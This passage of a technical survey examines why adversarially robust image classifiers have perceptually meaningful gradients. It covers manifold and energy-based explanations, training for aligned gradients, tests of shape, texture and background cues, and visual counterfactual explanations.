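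### Measurements against diffusion models

Srinivas and colleagues tested the prediction by training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a gradient-norm penalty, randomised smoothing, a related smoothness penalty or ℓ2 adversarial training, each at many strengths. To estimate the manifold, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into 128 numbers and reconstructs it from them. The directions in which the reconstruction can change as these numbers vary give a 128-dimensional tangent space in the 3,072-dimensional pixel space.

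With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to random off-manifold changes than to on-manifold changes of the same size. Stronger robust training steadily lowered off-manifold sensitivity, while on-manifold sensitivity at first stayed about the same. Beyond some strength, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy fell steeply with it. The pattern was similar across training methods.

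To measure how meaningful the gradients were, they compared them with the score of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. If D(x, σ) is its cleaned-up version of a noisy image x, then its estimate of the score is

(D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

They measured the similarity between this score and the classifier's gradient with LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the activity they produce in AlexNet. LPIPS agrees well with human judgements of image similarity, though gradient maps are an unusual input for it.

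On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with the strength of robust training, peaked and then fell. It also rose with robustness for adversarially trained networks on ImageNet and on a 64×64-pixel version of ImageNet. On the smaller version, they also trained networks with excessive robustness, and both accuracy and similarity declined. They distinguish three regimes:

- Weakly robust networks are accurate but sensitive to off-manifold changes, and their gradients look like noise.
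- "Bayes-aligned" networks are accurate and much less sensitive off the manifold, and their gradients resemble the score.
- Excessively robust networks also ignore changes along the manifold, so they lose accuracy and their gradients become less meaningful.

More robustness therefore does not always give better pictures, which may matter when choosing a training radius.

These sensitivity measurements do not show that most of a robust network's gradient lies on the manifold. They compare changes of equal size, but the off-manifold directions outnumber the on-manifold ones by 2,944 to 128. To first order, the two sensitivities are equal when only 128/3,072, or 4%, of the gradient's squared length lies on the manifold. If on-manifold changes moved the output three times as much as off-manifold ones, the share would still be only 28%.

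The alignment scores that Smith and colleagues measured for face classifiers are closer to the quantity in the theorem. Squaring them gives an on-manifold share of about 2% for the standard classifier and 18% for the better of the two adversarially trained ones. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) also reports low scores throughout the attack for classifiers with standard training. Robust training moves the gradient towards the manifold, but on these estimates most of the gradient remains outside it.

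Srinivas and colleagues tested the distinction between signal and distractor on a version of MNIST in which every image contained a digit and, above or below it, the letter "A". They added noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger, in relative terms, for an adversarially trained one. The letter is a clear distractor because it is always the same. Backgrounds in photographs vary and often correlate with the label, so the result may not carry over to them.

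They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness, and that the diffusion score is only a stand-in for the gradient of the ideal classifier, which nobody can compute. Later work still relies on the account. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites it as a reason to use adversarially trained networks when searching for realistic changes to an image.

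### Reading class scores as energies

The older account needs no manifold. In an energy-based model, a function E assigns a number to every image, and images with lower energy are more probable:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that any ordinary classifier can be read this way. Let z_y(x) be its logit for class y, and treat −z_y(x) as the energy of image x together with label y:

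p(x, y) = exp(z_y(x)) / Z

Adding up over the classes gives p(x) = Σ exp(z_j(x)) / Z. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the classifier's usual class probabilities, so this reading changes none of its answers. The probability of an image within class y is p(x, y) / p(y), and therefore

log p(x|y) = z_y(x) − log Z − log p(y)

Only the first term depends on x. Taking the gradient gives

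∇ log p(x|y) = ∇z_y(x)

The gradient of a class logit is thus the score of the class under the classifier's implied model of images. Maximising the target logit, as Kaur and colleagues did with smoothed networks, moves an image towards those most probable for the class under that model. If the model resembles the real distribution of dog images, the result should look like a dog.

A targeted cross-entropy attack instead maximises log p(t|x), whose gradient is ∇ log p(x|t) − ∇ log p(x). The attack therefore favours features that distinguish the target class from images in general, and it can leave out features that all classes share.

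### A free function in the logits

Nothing in ordinary training requires the implied model to be accurate. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed this with a simple construction. Take any function g(x) and add it to every logit:

z̃_i(x) = z_i(x) + g(x) for every class i

Adding g(x) to every logit multiplies each exponential by exp(g(x)), which cancels when the network computes its class probabilities. The new classifier therefore gives the same probabilities as the old one for every image, and has the same loss and loss gradient. But every logit gradient now contains an extra ∇g(x), which can be anything. With a suitable g, maximising the "dog" logit could produce an image of a teapot.

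*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates a similar problem on VGG19, an older ImageNet network. After the network was altered in a way that kept its class probabilities the same, heat maps based on the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture regardless of its content, while heat maps based on the probabilities did not change.

The objection applies to only some of the images discussed so far. Tsipras et al. and Santurkar et al. made their pictures using the cross-entropy loss, so adding g would not affect them. The smoothed-network pictures come from a logit, so they could contain structure that plays no part in classification. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju also used logit gradients when they compared classifiers with diffusion models.

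*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* argues that robust classifiers resist such manipulation because adversarial training depends on their gradients. This does not fully answer the objection, because PGD follows the loss gradient during training and g does not change that gradient.

Loss gradients are not fully reliable either. Srinivas and Fleuret show that a very fine ripple can change them greatly while barely changing the loss. A ripple of height 0.001 in one logit changes no log-probability by more than 0.001, but its slope can be arbitrarily steep. The worst-case loss within the training radius also changes by at most 0.001, so a robust model would remain robust. Therefore, neither accuracy nor robustness logically guarantees meaningful gradients. Whether a model has them depends on which of many equally good functions training finds.

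Srinivas and Fleuret then asked why the gradients of real networks have any visible structure. They suspected that the implied model of images partly matches the real one, and tested this by changing the match in ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Score matching trains the logit gradient to agree with the score of the data. The exact score is unknown, but minimising

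E[ trace(∇²z_y(x)) + ½‖∇z_y(x)‖² ]

has the same effect, because this quantity differs from the average squared error only by a constant and a scale. The trace is negative where the logit has a peak, so the first term favours peaks at real images, and the second keeps the slope there small. They also trained a network with "anti-score-matching", which pushes the trace up and worsens the match.

They generated images from noise by raising a class logit, then asked an independently trained classifier to identify the class.

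| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

None of the generated images looked realistic, but the two networks in the last two rows produced smoother, less noisy images and had gradients that looked more meaningful. The standard network's implied model gave noisy images a higher probability than real ones. Surprisingly, the gradient penalty worked better than score matching, although it contains no explicit model of images.

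Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the pixels with the smallest gradient values and measured how well the standard network still classified the images. Gradients from the score-matched and penalised networks were better than the standard network's own gradients at finding pixels it could do without. A clear gradient map can thus be useful because it contains information about the photographs, such as where the object is, even when it comes from a different model. Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that logit gradients describe the implied model of images more than how the classifier decides, and advised against using them to explain classifiers.

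### What adversarial training does to the energy

Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that adversarial training has an effect similar to score matching. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, investigated how this could happen. They write the cross-entropy loss as a difference of two energies:

L(x, y) = E(x, y) − E(x), where E(x, y) = −z_y(x) and E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_j(x))

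An untargeted attack raises this difference. Zhu and colleagues measured both energies over 50 rounds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The attacks found points near the training images where E(x, y) was higher, and each network update then lowered it there. Repeating this should make the energy low and flat around real images. In a plot around one photograph, the standard network's energy was steep and its low region lay away from the photograph, so moving toward lower energy would lead away from real images. The robust network's energy was flatter and lower near the photograph.

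The loss constrains only the difference between the energies, so training could also succeed by raising E(x). Zhu and colleagues found that the updates changed E(x) in no consistent direction. They describe the good shape of E(x, y) as a by-product of adversarial training. The evidence against the free function g is limited to what happened to the logits in these networks and doesn't show that it had to happen.

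They also found that E(x, y) alone generated better images than the full loss, which they attribute to label-independent noise from the poorly trained E(x). This may explain why Kaur and colleagues got better images from the logit than from cross-entropy.

Adding random noise should also produce high-energy points near real images, but less efficiently than an attack. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on noisy images at three noise levels. At the highest level, 24/255, the generated cars, birds and ships were recognisable, while at 8/255 the shapes were hard to make out. Accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same for all three classifiers. Zhu and colleagues did not average the gradient over noisy copies, as randomised smoothing does, although their search added a little noise at each step. Training on noise can therefore produce recognisable images without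 that averaging, a question the smoothing experiments had left open.

On the energy account, a better implied model should give better images even without much robustness, and there is some evidence for this. Grathwohl and colleagues trained one network as both a classifier and an energy-based model. It classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and they reported improved robustness, but Zhu and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to 6.11% under PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Its score still matched the data much better than that of an adversarially trained classifier (0.330 against 2.83 on a measure where lower is better, with 6.97 for a standard classifier). Its images also had a better Fréchet Inception Distance (38.4 against 60.9). Robustness is therefore one way to get an implied model that generates recognisable images, but a fragile network can also have one.

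Zhu and colleagues combined the two kinds of training, which raised accuracy under the same attack to 30.55% and gave a distance of 38.24. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model* (2022) extends the approach to networks trained without labels, and *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) extends it by using energies to pursue accuracy, robustness and image generation together.

### Training for aligned gradients directly

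If robustness produces aligned gradients, perhaps aligned gradients also produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed images. To the usual loss they added

λ Σ [1 − cos(∇z_t(x), g(x, t))] (sum over all classes t)

where g(x, t) is a target direction that should make image x look more like class t. The cosine ignores the length of the gradient, so the term does not simply penalise steep slopes.

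The experiments used four kinds of target. Three are crude and point from x towards an image r that represents class t, so g(x, t) = r − x. The image r is either one fixed training image, the average of the class, or the image of that class nearest to x. The fourth estimates the gradient of log p(t|x) by subtracting a diffusion model's unconditional score from its score for class t. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

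| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 attack at 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Towards one image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Towards the nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Diffusion-based target | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

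Ganz and colleagues looked at the images and confirmed that targeted large-epsilon attacks on their networks added features of the target class. Increasing λ made these features clearer and the network more robust. The diffusion-based target also worked on CIFAR-100. On STL, a small set of larger photographs, it gave 65.96% accuracy under ℓ2 attack, compared with about 46% for adversarial training. It also gave higher accuracy than ℓ2 adversarial training when they doubled the attack radius to 1 (30.43% against 18.81%).

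This is good evidence that changing the gradient's direction can make a network robust, but it is less clear that the direction has to be meaningful to people. If a network matched the class-average target exactly for every possible image, each logit could depend only on the distance between the image and the class average, because only such functions have gradients that always point towards or away from one fixed point. The network would then closely resemble the radial basis function networks whose adversarial digits looked like the target class. The crude targets may therefore give robustness by pushing the network towards a simple, smooth rule. Replacing each class average with a fixed patch of static during training would help to separate the effect of smoothness from the effect of meaning.

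The crude targets also worked much less well for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They gave only 14% to 15% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack and at most 0.21% under the ℓ∞ attack. The diffusion-based target gave 61.02% and 22.1%, so target quality mattered a great deal for at least this architecture.

### Searches that start from noise

In a March 2026 study, Salvatore and colleagues found much weaker alignment. For each CIFAR-10 class, they identified enough of the main directions of variation in real photographs to cover 90% of that variation. They then compared these with the main directions of variation in the images accepted after a search from noise.

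The two sets of directions overlapped about as much as randomly chosen ones for standard models, and only slightly more for the most robust models. Adding more directions from the accepted images increased the overlap barely faster than adding random directions would. For robust models, the mix of coarse and fine patterns was closer to that of photographs but still did not match it.

This is consistent with the measurements of Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, because they examined gradients at real photographs. An image of random noise is too far from the manifold for the theorem to apply. Insensitivity to off-manifold changes could contribute to the poor overlap. If a classifier ignores static, removing it has little effect on the output, so the search would leave the starting image's static in the result, where it would dominate the comparison.

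But leftover static is unlikely to be the main reason for the most robust models. Searches on these models moved the image by a squared distance of about 600, compared with an average of 512 between two random noise images, so they had replaced most of the starting image. Yet the results still varied in about 250 directions, far more than photographs do. These models therefore accept a much wider range of images as members of a class than really belong to it, and a search can find many that do not look natural. Starting from a photograph avoids much of this problem because the photograph already has natural shapes, shading and layout.

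### Sparse gradients

The sparsity theory of Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, published in October, addresses part of the missing proof about robust training. A saliency map displays the size of the input gradient at each pixel, and adversarially trained networks tend to have maps in which most values are close to zero. Lunk and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer, two classes and a variant of adversarial training. They proved that as the data and the network grow and the training radius shrinks to zero at a suitable rate, training approaches a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among such classifiers, minimises

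E[‖∇f(x)‖*] + α · (a measure of the network's complexity)

For ℓ∞ attacks, the norm ‖·‖* is the sum of the absolute gradient values, and penalising this sum tends to set many of the values to zero. For ℓ2 attacks, it is the Euclidean length, and penalising that has no such tendency. In experiments with ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ℓ∞ adversarial training made gradients sparser. ℓ2 adversarial training did not increase Hoyer sparsity, one of the two sparsity measures that Lunk and colleagues used.

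The theorem gives a precise sense in which robust training selects among equally accurate functions. An explanation needs this because the loss gradient can contain ripples that do not affect accuracy. But the theorem assumes that the data have positive probability everywhere in the region under study. That region therefore has no off-manifold directions, so the theorem cannot show that robust training removes them. Sparsity is also unlikely to explain why large-epsilon images are recognisable, since ℓ2-robust models produce recognisable images too.

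### Whether the accounts compete

The two accounts largely describe the same effect when the gradient is taken at a photograph. The score of a class lies along the manifold, so a classifier whose gradient resembles a difference between class scores will also be relatively insensitive to off-manifold changes. The gradient-norm penalty helps in both accounts, because it removes the off-manifold part of the gradient in one and improves the classifier's implied model of images in the other.

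Once the image has left the manifold, as it may during a large-epsilon search, the score of an image generator points back towards natural images, because removing the static makes the image more probable. The gradient of an ideal classifier does not necessarily do so, because static that makes every class less probable by the same factor has no effect when the classifier compares the classes. A search on the class logit could therefore remove static that a search on the cross-entropy loss would leave in place, provided that the logit contains a good implied model. Zhu and colleagues saw better images from the logit, which is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it.

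The relation to non-robust features is less settled. Salvatore and colleagues point out that other researchers have also found adversarial examples on the manifold, so off-manifold sensitivity cannot account for all fragility. A faint pattern that predicts the label in real photographs must vary between them, which makes it part of the data's distribution. An ideal classifier would use this pattern, and the classifier's gradient could then contain something that looks like static to a person. Such a pattern would be a counterexample to the hypothesis that gradients are meaningful whenever they lie on the signal manifold.

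The measurements may hide this conflict. An autoencoder that compresses each picture into 128 numbers has to discard most of its fine detail, so it would probably treat a faint predictive pattern, which is a non-robust feature, as noise outside the manifold. Repeating the CIFAR-10 measurements with autoencoders that keep more detail would help to distinguish such patterns from actual noise. If much of a standard network's gradient moved into the tangent space, beyond what the added dimensions alone would produce, its static would consist partly of real patterns in photographs. If it did not, more of the static would come from directions that the data never constrained.

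## Tests where the features a model uses are known or measured separately

Nobody has a list of the features that a network uses on ordinary photographs, so researchers cannot check a large-epsilon image against one. They have identified features separately in two ways. Some built images in which only one part carries information about the label. Others altered one cue in real photographs, such as texture or background, and measured how far accuracy fell. Most of these studies did not make large-epsilon images, so their results can be compared with such images only indirectly.

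### A planted digit

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two 28×28 blocks, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other holds a square crossed by lines, which carries no information about it. The digit is equally likely to be on the top or bottom. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square left almost every prediction unchanged, so the predictions must depend on the digit.

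The input gradients of the standard networks were large in both blocks, while those of the ℓ2-robust networks were large only on the digit. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call feature leakage. They explain that the digit is in the other block in about half of the training images, and a standard network's gradient marks everywhere a digit could be, as well as where it is. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top. The standard networks' gradients then highlighted the digit and not the square.

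They also proved that leakage occurs in a simpler setting. In the simplest version, each example is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is the signal, a +1 or −1 that gives the label, and the other nine numbers are 0. They showed that the kind of classifier an extremely wide network with one hidden layer should converge to in training has equally large gradients at all five positions where the signal can appear. In experiments, standard networks behaved this way, but networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 0.35 had large gradients only at the position that held the signal.

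A short calculation shows why robust training helps here. A rule that adds up the first five numbers gives the right answer on every unaltered example, and its gradient is the same at all five positions. But an attack that lowers each number by 0.35 takes the sum from 1 to −0.75, so the rule fails. A rule that reads only the number with the largest absolute value still works, because the signal stays at 0.65 or above and the others at 0.35 or below. Its gradient is non-zero only at the signal. Shah and colleagues leave open how robust training suppresses leakage in deep networks.

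The standard network's gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since digit strokes in the other block could well change the score. It is misleading only when used to identify which part of this image decided the prediction. A large-epsilon attack on such a network might therefore draw strokes over the square, showing the right kind of feature in a place that had no influence on the original prediction. Shah and colleagues examined gradients only at unaltered images, so this remains untested.

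For photographs, they ranked the pixels of each image by gradient size, then trained new networks on images that kept only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. With standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels led to higher accuracy than the highest-ranked ones when less than 40% of the pixels were kept. With robust ResNets, the highest-ranked pixels were better, and the gap grew with the training radius. This result favours robust gradients, but the test measures which pixels are useful for training a new network, and the original network may use different ones.

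BlockMNIST is also an easy test for a robust model. Like the MNIST test with the added letter "A", it has one large informative feature and nothing that competes with it, whereas photographs usually contain several cues at once.

### Shape, texture and colour

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested ResNet-18s on photographs altered in three ways. Style transfer changed the textures but kept most outlines. Saturation pushed every colour value close to 0 or 1 and also kept outlines. Shuffling cut the photograph into a grid and rearranged the pieces, which kept small textures but broke up the object. Because robust networks are less accurate than standard ones, the control was a standard network with too little training ("underfit") and about the same accuracy as the robust networks.

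The table gives results for Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories. The last three columns include only images that the network classified correctly before they were altered.

| Training | Unaltered | Repainted | Saturated | Shuffled, 4×4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 51.5% |
| Standard, underfit | 69.0% | 9.8% | 23.1% | 33.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 66.4% | 19.8% | 51.9% | 20.1% |

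The robust network did much better on saturated images and slightly better on repainted ones. It did much worse on shuffled images, but this is weaker evidence that the robust network relies on shape, because the underfit network also lost 18 of the 31 percentage points.

A preference for coarse patterns of any kind could explain much of the robust networks' apparent preference for shape. Zhang and Zhu also filtered the photographs by spatial frequency. With only coarse patterns left, an ℓ∞-robust network classified 71.1% of them correctly and the standard network 15.8%. With only fine patterns left, the figures were 3.6% and 16.5%, respectively.

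The best-known test of this preference comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). It uses style transfer to put the texture of one class on the shape of another, such as elephant skin on a cat, and counts how often a convolutional network's (CNN's) answer matches each cue. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, ran this cue-conflict test on three standard networks and three robust ones. The robust networks were trained at a radius of 3, with the same settings as Santurkar and colleagues used. Among answers that matched either cue, 67% matched the shape for the robust networks and 25% for the standard ones. These percentages exclude the images on which the network's answer matched neither cue, which made up at least a quarter of the total.

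Chen and colleagues also removed texture in other ways. On photographs reduced to pure black and white, the robust ResNet-50 scored 53.9% and the standard one 17.0%. On silhouettes, the scores were 22.3% and 4.0%. But the robust networks had more units that detected simple textures and colours than the standard ones, and fewer that detected objects. Some texture units were also useful for recognising shapes. Fur could therefore appear in a large-epsilon image even if the network relies more on shape than texture overall.

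Colour matters too. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, reversed the colours of ImageNet photographs and found that a robust model lost more accuracy than a standard one. The standard ResNet-50 fell from 75.8% to 32.4%, and the robust one from 71.5% to 23.3%. This makes sense if small perturbations don't remove colour that covers a broad area. When an attack on a robust model adds an orange, striped tiger, the orange may change the model's answer more than the tiger's outline does.

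Later studies complicate the contrast. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (2023) found that adversarial training also raised the shape preference of XCiT, a type of vision transformer, but lowered accuracy on many kinds of altered images. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reported that an adversarially trained model's shape preference was still well below the human range.

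Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, question the cue-conflict test. When ordinary ImageNet CNNs could choose among all their labels, they identified the shape in only 4% of the test's images and the texture in 21%. People also disagreed about many of the textures. Because the score is a ratio, a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

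Kim and colleagues made separate, cleaner images for shape and texture, and scored each network by how high it ranked the correct label. They compared 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s with a standard one. The adversarially trained networks showed a clear increase in shape preference on the cue-conflict test (p = 0.00005), but no significant change on the new test (p = 0.49). The null result is limited evidence that the preference stayed the same, because Kim and colleagues had assumed in advance that it would and counted the result as a sign that their test works. A non-significant result from 12 models also cannot rule out a moderate change.

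The claim that standard networks depend mainly on texture is also disputed. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues against it, using experiments that suppress particular cues. The figures of 67% and 25% are therefore a poor summary of how the two kinds of network differ. The results on saturated images, silhouettes and filtered photographs are more reliable because they do not depend on style transfer.

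Shape and texture may not cover everything a model uses either. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes heavily altered CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 still classified correctly. Their measured texture similarity to the originals fell to zero, but some of the edges survived. A vision transformer recognised the images less well than a second CNN did. Transformers rely more on shape, so it should have done better if the edges had preserved the object's shape. The ResNet therefore probably relied on something other than visible texture or a readable outline.

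### Backgrounds

The pictures from robust models often show an animal's face or body, which suggests that these models look at the animal. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, tested this with RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the object. They added random noise either to the object or to the background, at seven strengths, and measured accuracy in each case. If a is the accuracy with noise on the object, b the accuracy with noise on the background and m their mean, the relative foreground sensitivity is

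(b − a) / (2 · min(m, 1 − m))

The denominator is the largest possible gap at that mean. With a = 60% and b = 80%, for example, the value is 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33. A positive value means noise on the object does more harm.

Robust ResNets had the lowest values of all the groups tested, much lower than standard ResNets. They were also among the models that lost the most accuracy when the background was made plain grey. Yet Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps of the regions that matter to a network, gave similar maps for all the models, so the maps did not show the difference measured in the noise test.

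*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) extended the comparison to 20 adversarially trained ResNets. One test pastes objects from nine broad ImageNet classes onto new backgrounds, from either the same class or a random one. When the backgrounds changed from same-class to random, a standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and an ℓ2-robust one trained with a radius of 5 lost 18.9%. In a second test, Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and 95% of the training images have the matching background. When the background did not match, all ten ℓ2-robust models and six of the ten ℓ∞-robust models lost more accuracy than the standard ones.

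A simple linear example explains both the effect and the role of the norm. Suppose an object cue and a background cue are equally strong and both agree with the label. A model can give the object a weight of 1, or give each cue a weight of ½, and get the same score on unaltered images. An ℓ2 attack of radius ε lowers the score by ε in the first model but by only

ε · √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.71ε

in the second, because the attacker has to divide the budget between two cues. Under the ℓ∞ norm, changing one cue doesn't use up the allowance for the other, and the loss is ε in both models. The theory in *Explicit Tradeoffs* predicts that ℓ∞ training increases reliance on the background only where changing the background takes larger pixel changes than changing the object.

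Neither study included an adversarially trained transformer, so the result may not hold for newer architectures. More recent work gives the result some support. In the 2025 study of visual diets, the internal features of an adversarially trained model grouped images mainly by scene rather than by object shape. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) also builds on the finding that adversarial training can make a model less reliable when such correlations change.

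Some of the tested models, with ℓ2 training radii of 1 and 3, are of the same kind as those used to make the recognisable pictures. A model whose large-epsilon images show a clear animal face may therefore still depend more on the background than a standard model does.

### Two cues with different pixel costs

An attack can also leave out a cue that the model uses heavily. Consider a hypothetical linear classifier for cats and dogs, in which every cat photograph has a typical cat background and every dog photograph a typical dog background. The face and the background predict the label equally well, but the face covers fewer pixels. Let the face have a value of +2 for cats and −2 for dogs, and the background +10 and −10, measured as ℓ2 lengths along two patterns at right angles. Turning a cat's face into a dog's then takes a change of length 4, while replacing the background takes 20. The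 model's score is

s = 0.5 · face + 0.1 · background

and a positive score means "cat". On a cat photograph, each cue contributes exactly 1.

PGD follows the weights, so it changes the face five times as much as the background.

| Image | Face | Background | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | +2 | +10 | 2 |
| Dog photograph | −2 | −10 | −2 |
| Cat photograph after PGD, radius 4 | −1.92 | +9.22 | −0.04 |
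| Cat's face on a dog's background | +2 | −10 | 0 |
| Dog's face on a cat's background | −2 | +10 | 0 |

Replacing the background in a real photograph has exactly the same effect as replacing the face, and either change leaves the model's output tied between cat and dog. But the attack has moved the face 98% of the way to a dog's and the background only 4%, so a viewer would conclude that the model recognises faces. A larger probe radius doesn't help much. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the background doesn't look more like a dog's than a cat's until the radius reaches 51, and by then the face is grossly exaggerated.

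Robust training can produce the opposite error. For these data, the linear classifier that withstands the largest ℓ2 attack has weights proportional to the strength of each cue, 2 for the face and 10 for the background. PGD then changes both cues at the same rate relative to their strengths, and at a radius of 20.4 the picture shows a complete dog in a typical dog setting. The background supplies 100 of the 104 units in the score on a cat photograph, so a cat with a dog's face would still get the label "cat". A viewer couldn't tell from the picture, which contains both cues, that the face hardly matters.

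An ℓ∞ probe would avoid some of this competition but would still show some cues more clearly than others, because a fixed change per pixel is easier to see in a faint pattern than in a strong one.

### A sufficient change and a complete account

A successful attack proves that the whole change, including any part that nobody notices, is enough to change the model's answer for that image. It doesn't prove that the change is necessary or that other changes wouldn't work. A complete account would list every cue that affects the model's answers on real photographs, how much each one contributes, and how they combine.

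The direction of the attack also affects which cues appear. Suppose a model labels an image "bird" whenever it detects either a beak or open water. An attack can make the model label a photograph of a car "bird" by adding just one of these cues, usually the one that requires less pixel change. If a photograph already has both cues, the attack must remove both to get rid of the "bird" label. Attacks towards and away from a class can therefore reveal different cues, although neither shows how often each cue determines the label in practice.

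Measuring that requires changing the cues in real photographs, separately and together, as the background tests do. Ten cues that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and the tests can cover only the cues that someone thought to include. A large-epsilon image can suggest a cue to test. For example, blue sky appeared when Santurkar and colleagues tried to turn a zebra into a horse, and pasting horses onto other backgrounds would measure how much that model depends on the sky.

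## Using the images to explain and audit classifiers

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a dog "cat" and its developer wants to know why. One kind of answer is a visual counterfactual, a picture of what would have had to be different. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, define it as the image z that solves

maximise pₜ(z) over all images z with ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε

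where x is the photograph and pₜ is the classifier's probability for the target class t. This is a targeted large-epsilon attack under another name. If the target is "dog", the result shows what the model missed in the photograph. If the target is "cat", it shows what would make the model surer of its mistake.

A useful counterfactual should also look like a real member of the target class. The formula does not require this, so the realism has to come from the classifier or from something added to the search.

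### Robustness away from the training data

Adversarial training makes a model robust near its training images, but a user may submit a picture of something else entirely. Augustin, Meinke and Hein therefore added a second term to the training objective and called the method RATIO:

min over θ of E_in[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε_in of L(x + δ, y) ] + λ · E_out[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε_out of L(x + δ, uniform) ]

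The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second uses pictures that belong to none of the classes. An adversarial attack alters these pictures to make the model confident, and the model is then trained to spread its probability evenly over all the classes. For Restricted ImageNet, these pictures came from the ImageNet classes that the dataset leaves out.

On CIFAR-10 test photographs, RATIO produced counterfactuals very similar to those from ordinary adversarial training. Both methods added pointed ears to cats, wheels to cars and antlers to deer. On Restricted ImageNet, RATIO's counterfactuals showed features of the target class, but misaligned parts often made them recognizable as synthetic.

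The two methods differed more when the search started from a picture outside the ten classes. The adversarially trained model became very confident before strong features of the class were visible, whereas RATIO's confidence matched what the picture showed more closely. Even without an attack, the adversarially trained model gave pictures outside the classes an average top probability of 55.8%, compared with 33.9% for RATIO. This matters for explanation because someone has to decide when to stop the search. If confidence rises only as features appear, a picture that the model classifies with high confidence will show at least some of what the model responds to.

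### How the norm moves the change

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, showed that one robust ResNet-50 can give quite different explanations depending on how the search measures distance. The ℓp norm of a change δ is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). For a linear score with weights w, if we ignore the limits on pixel values, the best change of a given ℓp length has

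|δᵢ| proportional to |wᵢ|^(1/(p − 1))

Under the ℓ2 norm, a value with ten times the weight changes ten times as much. Under the ℓ1.5 norm it changes a hundred times as much, and as p approaches 1, nearly the whole budget goes to the values with the largest weights.

The pictures fit this pattern. The ℓ1 search pushed single pixels to unnatural, extreme colours, and the ℓ2 search altered the background as well as the object. Boreiko and colleagues preferred ℓ1.5, which mostly changed the object. PGD is impractical for ℓ1.5 because there is no efficient way to project an image back onto the ball. They instead used a Frank-Wolfe search, which finds the best point in the ball for the current gradient and moves part of the way towards it.

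They also showed 94 sets of pictures to 18 machine-learning researchers who did not work on counterfactuals. The participants found meaningful features of the target class in 63.1% of the ℓ1.5 pictures, 64.0% of the ℓ2 pictures and 37.5% of the ℓ1 pictures. They called the ℓ1.5 pictures realistic (38.2% against 33.8%) and subtle (49.1% against 41.5%) more often than the ℓ2 pictures.

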